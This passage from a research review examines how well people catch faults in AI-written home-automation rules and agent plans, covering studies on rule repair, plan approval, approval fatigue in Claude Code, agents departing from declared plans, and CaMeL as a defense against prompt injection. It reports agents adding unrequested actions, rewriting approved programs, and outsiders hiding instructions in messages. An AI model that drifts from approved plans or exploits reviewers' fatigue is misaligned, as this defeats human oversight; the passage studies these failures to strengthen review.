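Short descriptions can leave out even more. In the IFTTT data that Huang and colleagues used, 82.8% of the descriptions only implied which devices or services a rule involved. For example, "Keeping me cozy" described a rule connecting a thermometer to an air conditioner. The householder's "let couriers in" is just as vague, and a reviewer who compares R5 with that request will find a match. Designs that keep outside text from changing an agent's plan would not help either, because the approved plan already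 allows an outside message to unlock the door.

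## What changes when a machine writes the rules and a person only reviews them?

A householder who writes a rule has to know which sensors the house has, how the software treats events and states, and which values to choose. If an AI model writes the rule, the householder only has to recognise whether it is right. In an experiment that compared two similar jobs, recognising a good rule was often much easier than writing one, but people doing it made mistakes that people writing rules rarely made.

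### Five faults in a simulated house

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, had 30 people repair faulty rules in a simulated house with 162 devices. The participants spent 84 hours on this in total. They walked through the house as if in a computer game, followed a daily routine until something went wrong, and then tried to fix the rules. Each person worked on five tasks:

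| Fault | Noticed at once? | Simplest repair |
|---|---|---|
| A light comes on even when the room is bright | Yes | Add a condition |
| A bedroom blind opens when it is dark outside | Yes | Add a condition |
| A light comes on too late in winter | Yes | Change a time |
| The garage door sometimes stays open | No | Add a rule |
| The entrance gate sometimes stays open all night | No | Add a rule |

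Ten people edited the rules by hand. Another ten marked on a timeline when a device had done something wrong or failed to act, and software used these reports to suggest repairs. The last ten said only which action happened too often or too rarely, and the software inferred from their behaviour when the mistakes had happened. For example, if someone closed a blind within a minute of a rule opening it, the software assumed the rule should not have opened it.

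The blind example shows how the software found repairs. The original rule, meant to let in sunlight, was roughly "IF bedroom brightness falls below level 1 THEN open blind". But the bedroom also goes dark when someone turns off the lamp to sleep, so the blind opened at night. The software added a condition with blanks, "WHILE [some device] has [some value]", and replayed the recorded evening without filling them in. This produced a logical formula for when the blind would have stayed closed. A constraint solver, a program that finds values that meet logical requirements, then filled in the blanks. One solution was to open the blind only while the brightness outside was above level 0.

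The software also tried deleting conditions, deleting rules and adding new rules. It kept any repair that fixed at least 30% of the reported or inferred mistakes, then ranked those repairs. A repair gained a point for each mistake it fixed, lost a point for each other action it cancelled, and lost a quarter of a point for each extra action it caused. Zhang and colleagues made the last penalty small because people in pilot tests minded extra actions less and sometimes liked them. A small penalty may suit lights and blinds, but it would be a poor way to rank repairs to R5, because an extra action there unlocks the front door.

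Five of the ten people making repairs by hand fully solved the winter light task, but no more than two fully solved any other task. The group that reported mistakes did much better. The paper's counts imply that nine of them fixed the bright-room light, eight the winter light, seven the garage door, six the gate and five or six the blind. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for the bright-room light, the garage door and the gate.

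The group for whom the software inferred mistakes also did better than the group that repaired rules by hand on every task but the gate, though only the difference for the light in the bright room was statistically significant. The software had little to learn from when nobody noticed a fault in time, as when the resident was asleep and didn't close the gate. It offered a correct repair in none of the ten gate sessions and in five of the ten garage-door sessions, where unrelated routines happened to provide useful evidence.

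### Approving a rule without understanding it

Many people failed to repair the rules by hand because they lacked knowledge that the software could supply. Four of the ten didn't realise the house had an outdoor brightness sensor, so they could not have written the best repair for the blind. Some added a rule to close the blind at ten in the evening, expecting this to stop the faulty rule from opening the blind later. Seven people, six of whom had programming experience, gave up on the garage door because they wanted a loop that would keep checking a sensor, which these rules don't allow.

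Others misunderstood the rules themselves, often because "if" and "while" have looser meanings in everyday speech. This confusion appeared in 21 of the 50 hand-repair sessions, and none of those 21 ended in a full solution. According to the paper's appendix, people with the same confusion succeeded in 4 of 13 sessions when they reported mistakes and in 1 of 8 when the software inferred them. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give these figures as 14 of 23 and 12 of 20, which the appendix lists for sessions in which people misread something.

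If the appendix is right, 5 of 21 sessions with confused participants succeeded with generated repairs, compared with none of 21 by hand. Even this gap may be partly due to the scoring. The researchers who coded the recordings were told to count anyone who solved a task by hand as understanding "if" and "while", even if the person never mentioned them, so they would have missed any confused participant who found the right repair by luck.

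On either set of figures, some people approved the right rule without understanding it. The person whose blind now stays shut still benefits, but a correct approval is weak evidence that the reviewer is competent. Someone who picks a good repair for the wrong reason may use the same reasoning to pick a bad one next time.

### Mistakes that reviewers make

People misread rules far more often when software wrote them. Zhang and colleagues report misreading in one session where participants repaired rules by hand, compared with 28 and 18 instances in the two groups with generated repairs. The appendix gives slightly different totals of 3, 23 and 20. Participants mistook "office" for "outside", "above" for "below", or "open" for "close".

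Zhang and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread rules they didn't write. These participants may also have misread rules because they had more to read, since the software could offer them a long list of repairs. Both explanations would apply to someone reviewing a long program from an AI model. According to the appendix, more than half of the sessions with misreading still succeeded. But the interviewers sometimes pointed out that a rule used a different sensor or meant "below" rather than "above", and a householder reading alone wouldn't have that help.

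In 10 of the 100 sessions with generated repairs, people rejected every correct repair they saw. One woman thought a WHILE part made a rule fire more often, so she turned down a condition that would have kept the blind closed at night. In another 15 cases, people chose the wrong description of the fault, for example by asking for an action to happen more often when it already happened too often. The software then couldn't suggest good repairs.

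The software could also show a picture of what each repair would have changed in the recorded history. The interviewers introduced this picture in the tutorial, but participants used it to make a decision in only 9 of the 100 sessions.

Participants averaged about eleven minutes per task when they reported mistakes, five when they worked by hand, and six when the software inferred the mistakes. The three groups gave their tools similar usability scores, averaging between 72 and 75 out of 100. People who usually failed therefore found their tool about as usable as people who usually succeeded, so a high usability score for an AI rule writer would be weak evidence that its users approve the right rules.

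### When the right answer may not be on the list

The participants' success depended on the software offering at least one correct repair. It could do this because it had a recording of the fault and kept only repairs that would have changed what happened. The participants also knew that the rules were faulty and had seen the problem.

Someone reviewing a new program from an AI model usually has none of these advantages. The program hasn't run, so there is no recording and no known fault. The model also tends to offer one program rather than a list, so the reviewer often can't compare options and pick the most plausible. They have to decide whether the program is good enough without a better version beside it.

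The sessions in which the software found no correct repair are closer to this situation, because people should have rejected every repair on the list. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often people did that or how often they approved a wrong repair. Those numbers would be better evidence about review than the success rates are.

Even a repair that fits the recording can fail later. One repair let the blind open only before a certain time, such as ten in the evening. This works for someone who goes to bed at half past ten, but if they go to bed at half past midnight, the blind opens because the rule treats that time as before ten in the evening. A reviewer who thinks only of last night would approve this repair, which Zhang and colleagues scored as correct but imperfect.

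### How often do AI models write the wrong rule?

Review matters more when a machine writes more faulty rules. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), researchers from the appliance maker Midea and four universities tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. In 150 of these tasks, the model had to write a standing rule that depended on a time, the state of the home, or both. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 70.7% of these rules right, and the worst, a small open model, got 21.3%. Gemini got 95.3% right on simple commands to one device.

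The models also made more errors in larger homes. In the smallest homes, the best model got 77.3% of rules right. In a home with 135 devices, no model got more than 60% right, though this figure is based on only 30 tasks. These results date from June 2026, and newer models probably make fewer errors.

Not all of these failures would be a problem for a careful reviewer. To pass, a rule had to trigger under exactly the same conditions as the reference answer and leave every other device unchanged, so some of the failed rules might have satisfied a resident. Other failures produced no rule to approve. For example, one model was asked to turn on the stair and corridor lights whenever someone was there, but it only looked up the sensors and asked the user a question about them.

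The models differed in how visible their errors would be. When they had to look up the devices themselves, GPT-5.4 left out or garbled a rule's conditions 44 times and wrote conditions that failed the check 18 times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6 and 15. A missing rule is much easier to notice than a wrong condition, so the total number of errors is a poor measure of how hard a model's work is to review.

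*FARM* (Badalov and Yoon, 2026) tested a system that builds IFTTT programs by choosing from 1,724 triggers and 1,287 actions. The system chose both correctly for 81% of clear requests, 62% of ambiguous ones, and 70% of requests that needed rarely used functions. These figures don't count errors in a rule's settings, so a weather alert for the wrong city could still count as correct.

Small error rates add up when a program contains several rules. If a model got 95% of rules right and its errors were independent, it would get all seven rules right in a program like the householder's only about 70% of the time. That figure doesn't include the faults that arise when correct rules run together.

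### What the errors look like

The errors in AI-written rules take several forms, and some are much harder to see than others:

| Error | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensor | The front door sets off a reminder about breakfast | *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* |
| Wrong setting | A rain alert covers the wrong place or uses an unintended threshold | Badalov and Yoon |
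| Missing delay | A reminder due an hour after waking arrives immediately | *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* |
| Missing condition | A reminder for coming home from work arrives after every outing | *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* |
| Unrequested action | A rule to save energy when nobody is home also locks the door | Yu and colleagues |
| Command instead of a rule | The system acts immediately on a request for a standing rule | Yu and colleagues |

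A wrong sensor is visible in the rule, but sensor names are among the words that participants in Zhang and colleagues' study misread, so a reviewer can read "outside" where the model mistakenly wrote "office". If the model omits a delay or condition, there is no wrong word to notice, so the reviewer has to remember the request and compare it with the rule. If the system wrongly treats a request as an immediate command and carries it out, there is no rule to review. Yu and colleagues saw this with SAGE, an older research system they compared with IoTGPT.

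Unrequested actions are visible too, but they can look like good ideas. In Yu and colleagues' tests, between 8% and 22% of IoTGPT's answers contained a command that the reference answer did not, depending on the language model. Some more capable models scored lower because they added more of these commands. Yu and colleagues argue that many of the additions were useful, including the door lock in the energy-saving rule. Some residents would agree, but the same rule could lock out someone who had stepped outside without a key. A reviewer has to notice that the energy-saving rule also locks the door, then decide whether they want it to.

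### Approving a description of the rule

In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, people approved a plain-language summary instead of the rule. Forty participants told a chat assistant what they wanted to remember and when. The assistant restated the reminder and asked them to confirm it. Another model then wrote the code in the background while the assistant confirmed the reminder and ended the conversation.

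The code fully matched the participant's intent for only 45.5% of the 233 reminders, although participants gave the system an average usability score of 80 out of 100. Participants never saw the code, so they couldn't catch these errors. In a follow-up with ten new participants and 60 reminders, newer models and a better-designed conversation raised the share of reminders with correct code to 76.7%.

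Even the improved system wrote correct code for a reminder to take supplements after dinner in only four of nine cases. One reason was that it could detect eating but didn't always distinguish dinner from other meals. A person could carefully read "Remind me to take my supplements after dinner", confirm it, and still get the reminder after breakfast. A summary is easier to read than a rule, but it may repeat the user's request instead of describing what the software will do.

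### The missing measurement

None of these 2026 evaluations had ordinary users look for faults in finished AI-written rules. *SMH-Bench* and *FARM* compared the models' output with reference answers. In the reminder study, people confirmed a summary. Yu and colleagues switched off all user feedback when they measured IoTGPT's accuracy. Their 15 participants rated whether the proposals were complete and suited a set of invented preferences, but the researchers didn't plant faults to see if participants would notice them.

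The effect of review on AI-written rules therefore has to be estimated from other evidence. If 30% of the rules are faulty, and a reviewer catches half of those but also rejects 10% of the sound ones, about 19% of the approved rules would still be faulty. To bring this below 5% while still rejecting 10% of the sound rules, the reviewer would have to catch about 89% of the faulty ones. Participants in McCall and colleagues' survey didn't reach that level for any pattern, even though they knew which one to look for.

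## Do people catch faults in an AI agent's plan before it runs?

Researchers have measured how well people catch faults in other kinds of plan. In *STL* by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), 62 people read formal instructions for a team of simulated players and judged whether the instructions would keep the team safe and let it win. They were right 45% of the time.

### Instructions for a game of capture the flag

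The game took place on a grid. Blue players had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Each set of instructions, called a specification, stated where the blue players had to be or must not be, and when. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a formal language for timed requirements. Blue could follow any plan that satisfied the specification, so participants had to consider every permitted plan. They chose among three answers: every permitted plan wins, no plan can satisfy the specification, or some permitted plan lets blue lose.

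A rule program poses a similar problem, even though it can't choose its own actions. Residents, couriers and the weather can trigger its rules in many different orders, and the program has to work in all of them.

Guessing at random would have been right a third of the time. But half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, which is better than the average participant did. This comparison is a little harsh, because participants got no credit for rejecting an unsafe specification for the wrong reason.

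Participants tended to answer "valid" whether or not the specification was valid. They gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications, but more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that could let blue lose. Both gaps were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively. A reviewer with this tendency would often approve the plans that most need stopping.

Siu and colleagues suspect that some participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A specification is unsafe if it allows even one losing plan, so finding a winning plan doesn't show that it is safe. The householder could easily make the same mistake with R5 by picturing a courier who arrives at noon when somebody is home and never thinking of a message from a stranger.

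Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. The length and depth of the specification also had no significant effect, although the specifications were all fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, so confidence was almost useless as a warning of mistakes. The 13 people who already knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and some of these experts did poorly.

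Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable by humans. Three cited social science in support, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. By contrast, several research groups have tested how people read trigger-action rules.

The experiment may understate how well people would catch faults at work. Most participants had only just learned the notation, and their pay rose with each correct answer but didn't fall if they missed a danger. On the other hand, half of the specifications were faulty, and reviewers who rarely see a faulty plan may be even more likely to approve one.

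### Training and better notation

People with training also make mistakes in this kind of logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which builds statements from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They began after a research talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed an error in the speaker's introduction to the logic. Over two years they surveyed 158 students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before.

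Some of the errors came from words whose formal meaning differs from their everyday one. In linear temporal logic, for example, "the door is locked until the courier arrives" is false if no courier ever comes, because "until" requires the second event to happen. The statement also allows the door to stay locked after the courier arrives, since it covers only the time before. Someone reading it as ordinary English could easily assume the opposite on both points.

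Greenman and colleagues found that people made the most errors when translating English into logic. This is somewhat encouraging for reviewers, who only read formulas that a machine has written. But people also made errors when translating formulas into English and when judging whether a formula was true of a given sequence of events.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences and found a milder version of their original result. Trained people usually gave more right answers than wrong ones. The exception was in one survey round, where right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones on sequences that broke the formula. The task was also easier than the game, because participants only had to check one sequence and choose between two answers.

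A different notation may help more than a translation into English. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) compares ordinary formulas with a hierarchical version that splits a long formula into levels. In one task, a robot arm had to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. The ordinary formula puts all of this in one expression. In the hierarchical version, the top line contains only the order of the three stages, and the lines below define each stage.

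Participants saw a formula and picked the matching description from four. They were right 65.0% of the time with the ordinary formulas and 86.3% with the hierarchical ones, which also took them less time, an average of 47 seconds instead of 78. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so they understood much of what they read.

These figures make both notations look better than they should, because Luo and Liu dropped the five lowest scorers from the 25 people they recruited. The two formulas for each task also weren't exactly equivalent, so part of the difference may come from what the formulas meant. Most importantly, no participant had to find a fault. A person can match a formula to "place the circle first" and still overlook an order of events in which the robot drops the heart.

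The hierarchical notation changed how a plan was organised, while Siu and colleagues changed only how the same specification was presented. Dividing a long program into stages may therefore be worth trying, even though rewriting each line in English had little effect.

### Plans for everyday errands

Many people now see an AI agent's plan as a numbered list of steps, while few will ever review one in temporal logic. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested such lists with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. Each person worked through six errands in a simulated environment, three with sound plans and three with flawed ones.

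About half the people in the experiment could edit the plan before it ran, while the rest had to take it as it was. Within each group, some people approved or corrected each action during the run, and others had to let the agent finish by itself. After the planning stage, everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

The 127 people who couldn't edit provide the best test of reading alone. They were in two groups, so the table gives a range where the groups differed. The last column shows how often the agent got the errand right without human help.

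| Errand | Plan | Did not trust the plan | Correct result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 3–6% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 13–16% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

People distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, averaged over the three errands of each kind. If they had rejected every plan they distrusted, the approved plans would have been no better than the full set. Experience with language models had almost no correlation with whether people's trust in the plans was well placed.

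But trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. With the flawed credit card plan, the agent still paid the bill correctly 78% of the time. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked. At least 80% of people trusted it.

That plan also shows how a faulty plan can look complete. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars, and then to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan mentioned both transactions but put them in one numbered step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so one of the transactions never happened. A reader who compared the plan with the request would find nothing missing. To spot the fault, they had to remember from the tutorial that each main step produced only one action.

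The trip to Japan went wrong for the opposite reason. The plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The plan left the choice among several itineraries to the agent, so people who were right to approve it still ended up with the wrong trip.

### Editing a good plan until it is worse

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. On the currency errand, some of them split the overloaded step in two, which raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%.

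Editing made the three sound plans worse. He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5, and the average ratings of these three fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. The effect was clearest for the alarms, where the agent got 75% to 82% of the results right after people edited the plan, compared with 89% to 95% when they couldn't edit it. The flawed plan for the television repair also got slightly worse.

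The delete button may explain part of this. People used it 394 times, more than twice as often as the button for adding a step, and deleting a step also removed all the details listed under it. One participant complained that the plans were "far too detailed". Another said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing also made people less confident in the plan and increased their mental effort and frustration. People who had edited the plans were no better at telling which ones to trust, so their lower confidence did not help them single out flawed plans.

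Approving each action during the run helped most with the Japan trip. Correct results rose from about 5% to about 23%, because some people noticed that the itinerary didn't match the request. The rest still went wrong, even though the agent had shown people its choice and waited for their approval.

Across all six errands, people who took part in both planning and execution got 56% of the results right, while the agent alone got 54%. People who could only edit the plan got 47%. He et al. found no consistent benefit from either kind of involvement.

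The study used only six errands, so a different set of flaws could have given quite different rates. The participants also had little at stake, because they earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result and exchanged no real money. Current models would make fewer of these errors, but people might still miss the ones that remain.

### Reviewing what an agent has already done

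People who review an agent's work after a run have more information than people who review only its plan. They can see the answer, the pages the agent visited and any assumptions it made along the way. If they still miss many errors, there is little reason to expect people to do better with the plan alone.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps. In the first study, they asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

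Participants could edit the agent's plan before this run, but doing so wouldn't have revealed the error. The agent made up the price only after it failed to find the real one, so a plan to "look up the youth price" would have looked sensible.

The next study tested three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A short text linked its statements to screenshots. A checklist set out what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

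| Summary | When the agent's answer was wrong | When the agent's answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier tasks. But the participants' explanations are consistent with the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

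This is a particular problem when people review a plan before it runs, because they have only the process to read. A plan can list the right steps in the right order without showing that one of them will go wrong.

In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that combined the checklist with the full record of the run. They compared it to a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the combined display, down from 271.

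The new display made people faster but didn't help them catch more errors. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

The new display also made participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence in these answers was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The checklist may have contributed, because people easily believe a column of green ticks, and it put a tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong.

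These figures are rough because they come from only 12 people, but the 54% catch rate is close to the 56% to 60% of faults that inspectors caught in spreadsheets. The 12 reviewers were familiar with AI agents, could search the web and knew they were taking part in a test.

### Taking part one step at a time

Some researchers conclude that people should work alongside the agent instead of reviewing a finished product. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Pista that was built on this principle. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. It explains the step and can show the formula and the cells involved. The user can then ask a question or correct the step. If later steps depend on the correction, Pista redoes them on a separate branch so the user can compare the two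 versions.

Sixteen people completed one spreadsheet task with Pista and another with a plain version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Participants found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 with the plain version. With Pista, they also explained more fully what the agent had done and why. Several said Pista had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which is the best evidence for taking part step by step.

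The evidence from Sabouri and colleagues is weaker than it sounds. They didn't plant a known number of faults, so the share that people found is unknown. The count of problems includes those that Pista pointed out, and the difference between the versions is about one extra problem in every three sessions. The claim that later review would have missed some errors rests on what participants said, because no separate group reviewed the same spreadsheets afterwards. The finished work was hardly better either, with 53% of the required parts correct instead of 50%.

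A check before the run may also have helped. Pista begins by listing its planned actions and the decisions the user may want to make, such as what to do about missing values. Five participants said this feature flagged discrepancies they would have missed. A good list of open decisions may therefore also help people review plans before they run. For example, it could prompt the householder to say which messages count as a delivery.

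Pista may also have made people less careful. One participant trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. This was reasonable if the steps really were easier to verify, but it resembles the false confidence Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their checklist.

Checking during a run more clearly saves time. A mistake in the third of thirty steps can spoil everything after it, so a person who finds it at the end may have to repeat most of the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used a mathematical model to decide when an agent should stop and ask. In its experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these stops than with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred the stops.

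Neither experiment compared step-by-step checks with a careful review of the whole plan beforehand. Step-by-step checks also require someone to be present while the agent works, and the owner of a rule program often won't be.

### What happens after the fiftieth prompt

Approval is already the usual safeguard for AI agents. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask people to approve individual actions. They argue that people are essential because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, which only the user can supply. But they also describe how users turn into "OK-button machines" when they face dozens of prompts in one session.

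The best figures on how often people approve an agent's commands come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before running most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

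A controlled test in the August 2026 article is more informative. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

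Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results to explain why it was making that check the default in place of human approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted folder would have done them no harm. For both reasons, people in real offices might not catch exactly 13.6% of dangerous commands, but neither reason easily explains why refusals became so much rarer as the number of prompts grew.

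Automatic checks also have a weakness, which supports part of Wang, Li and Tian's argument. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

People seem to treat plans differently from single commands. Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. This is the strongest sign that people can review plans without approving them automatically. Users see plans less often than commands, and plans describe the work in terms users care about. These users were also reviewing plans for their own projects, unlike the participants in the errands study, who distrusted only about 13% of plans.

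But the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch faults. Some users may have rejected a sound plan because they had changed their minds or wanted a different approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans had faults or how many faulty plans users approved.

Many users of Claude Code avoid the prompts by giving permission once in advance, much as the householder does with R5. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of its command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one allowing any Python program.

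## Does the agent do what the approved program says?

The effect of approving the householder's seven rules depends on how the system uses them as well as on their wording. For example, R7 requires the front door to be locked at 19:00. If the rules are a statement of intent, an AI agent reads them and chooses each action itself, so it may leave the door unlocked at 19:00 because a courier is running late. If they are a program, an interpreter (software that carries out instructions exactly as written) locks the door at 19:00 even if a model would have chosen otherwise. If they are a set of limits, software checks each action the agent attempts, and R7 becomes something like "never unlock the front door after 19:00". This would stop the agent from unlocking the door at 20:00 but wouldn't make it lock the door at 19:00.

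| Role of the plan | Who chooses each action | What the reader's approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The model, during the run | The instructions the agent starts with |
| Program | Whoever wrote the plan, in advance | The steps, their order and their conditions |
| Set of limits | The model, within the limits | The actions that software will block or hold back |

A plan is binding if it is a program or a limit, but not if it is only a statement of intent. IFTTT and Home Assistant run their rules as programs, but many AI agents receive a plan only as text to take into account.

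### When the plan is only advice

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such plans "only advisory". They examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that uses a language model to repair software faults. Its standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

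Liu and colleagues scored each run as the cube root of *a* × *b* × *c*. The first fraction, *a*, is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and *b* is the share that it began in the right order. The third, *c*, falls below 1 if the agent also did kinds of work that the plan didn't mention. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result without any testing gets 0.5 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 1 for *c*, for an overall score of 0.63. An agent can therefore get a respectable score while skipping every check in the plan, so the phases that the agents dropped matter more than their scores.

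Three of the four models often skipped the test that reproduces the fault. The models also did things that the plan left out. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often wrote the test anyway. When the phase was moved after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to do it first. An extra test is harmless, and here it was probably good judgement. But deleting an instruction doesn't forbid the action. If a householder deletes "turn off the hall camera" from a statement of intent, the agent can still turn off the camera if that seems helpful.

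All four models repaired fewer faults without the plan, and repeating it every five steps raised the number they repaired. Agents given no plan still followed much of the standard sequence, presumably because they had learned it in training. A run that matches the plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent was following it.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans that the agents wrote themselves. The model first declared a plan and then worked towards the goal one action at a time, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. Software then checked whether every step it could match to an action had happened in the declared order. The table gives the range across three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B):

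| Tasks | Runs that kept to the declared plan |
|---|---|
| Chores in a simulated home | 22–27% |
| Web tasks recorded from real sites | 28–45% |
| Software repairs | 12–25% |
| Tasks on working copies of websites | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. In the simulated home, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

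These percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement with the software was weak, at 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, so it is often debatable whether an agent has followed a plan written in prose. The test also allowed any number of extra actions between the planned ones, so an agent could have passed while doing things a reviewer never approved, such as switching off the camera between locking the door and taking the next planned step.

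None of these was a leading model, and stronger ones may follow their plans more closely. There is some evidence that plans can strongly influence newer models. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) used 160 customer-service and office tasks in which the agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first. Changing which one the plan listed first shifted the choices of two recent OpenAI models by 60 to 99 percentage points. But this experiment measured only a single choice early in a task. A model that follows a clear instruction about its next step can still drift from a ten-step plan as error messages and search results accumulate.

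### Plans that change during the run

Even an agent that follows its plan may rewrite it partway through. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether rewriting helps. Agents wrote programs to carry out tasks, and an AI model periodically reviewed each program while it ran. In one condition the program had to continue as written, and in another the reviewing model could replace everything that had not yet run.

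| Tasks | Completed when the program continued | Completed when the model could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, slower reasoning model reviewing | 13 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, fast model reviewing | 13 | 10–13 |
| 87 household tasks | 85 | 87 |
| 134 other household tasks | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks in everyday apps | 414 | 416 |

Some of the replacements were clearly worthwhile. One program was reading student records one at a time and would have used up its 100 permitted tool calls before finishing. Its replacement read them in batches and completed the task. In other runs, the model kept interrupting replacements that would have worked. One agent, sorting files into folders by date, replaced its program 71 times and failed. When Ning and colleagues replayed each replacement without further interruptions, 49 of the 71 completed the task.

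When an agent replaces the approved program, it runs one that nobody has read. The software could ask for approval again, but that brings back the stream of prompts that people stop reading. It could instead forbid replacements, which would have hurt results only a little on average on these tasks. The comparison understates how much a fully binding plan would hurt results, though, because agents in both conditions could still write a new program once the current one had ended.

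Oota and colleagues tested something closer to a binding plan. Software took the agent through a complete plan and didn't let it replan. For nine of the 12 combinations of model and task type, agents completed more tasks this way than when they chose one of four kinds of plan and had it only as advice. They completed fewer in two combinations and the same number in one, and some of the differences were small. In the simulated home, letting the agent revise the remaining steps as it went raised the completion rate by a further 4 to 11 percentage points. One of the largest gains in the paper, from 48% to 92%, came from letting the agent carry out several plans and choose the best result. That is easy in a simulation, but an agent in a real home can't carry out several plans and keep only the best result.

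### When software runs the plan

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to defend against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an e-mail or web page and the agent obeys them. CaMeL turns the agent's plan into a program. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) both describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a company called Acme.

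1. A planning model reads the user's request and none of the user's e-mails or files. It writes a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which amounts to "find the latest invoice from Acme, extract the amount and the account number, and send the payment".
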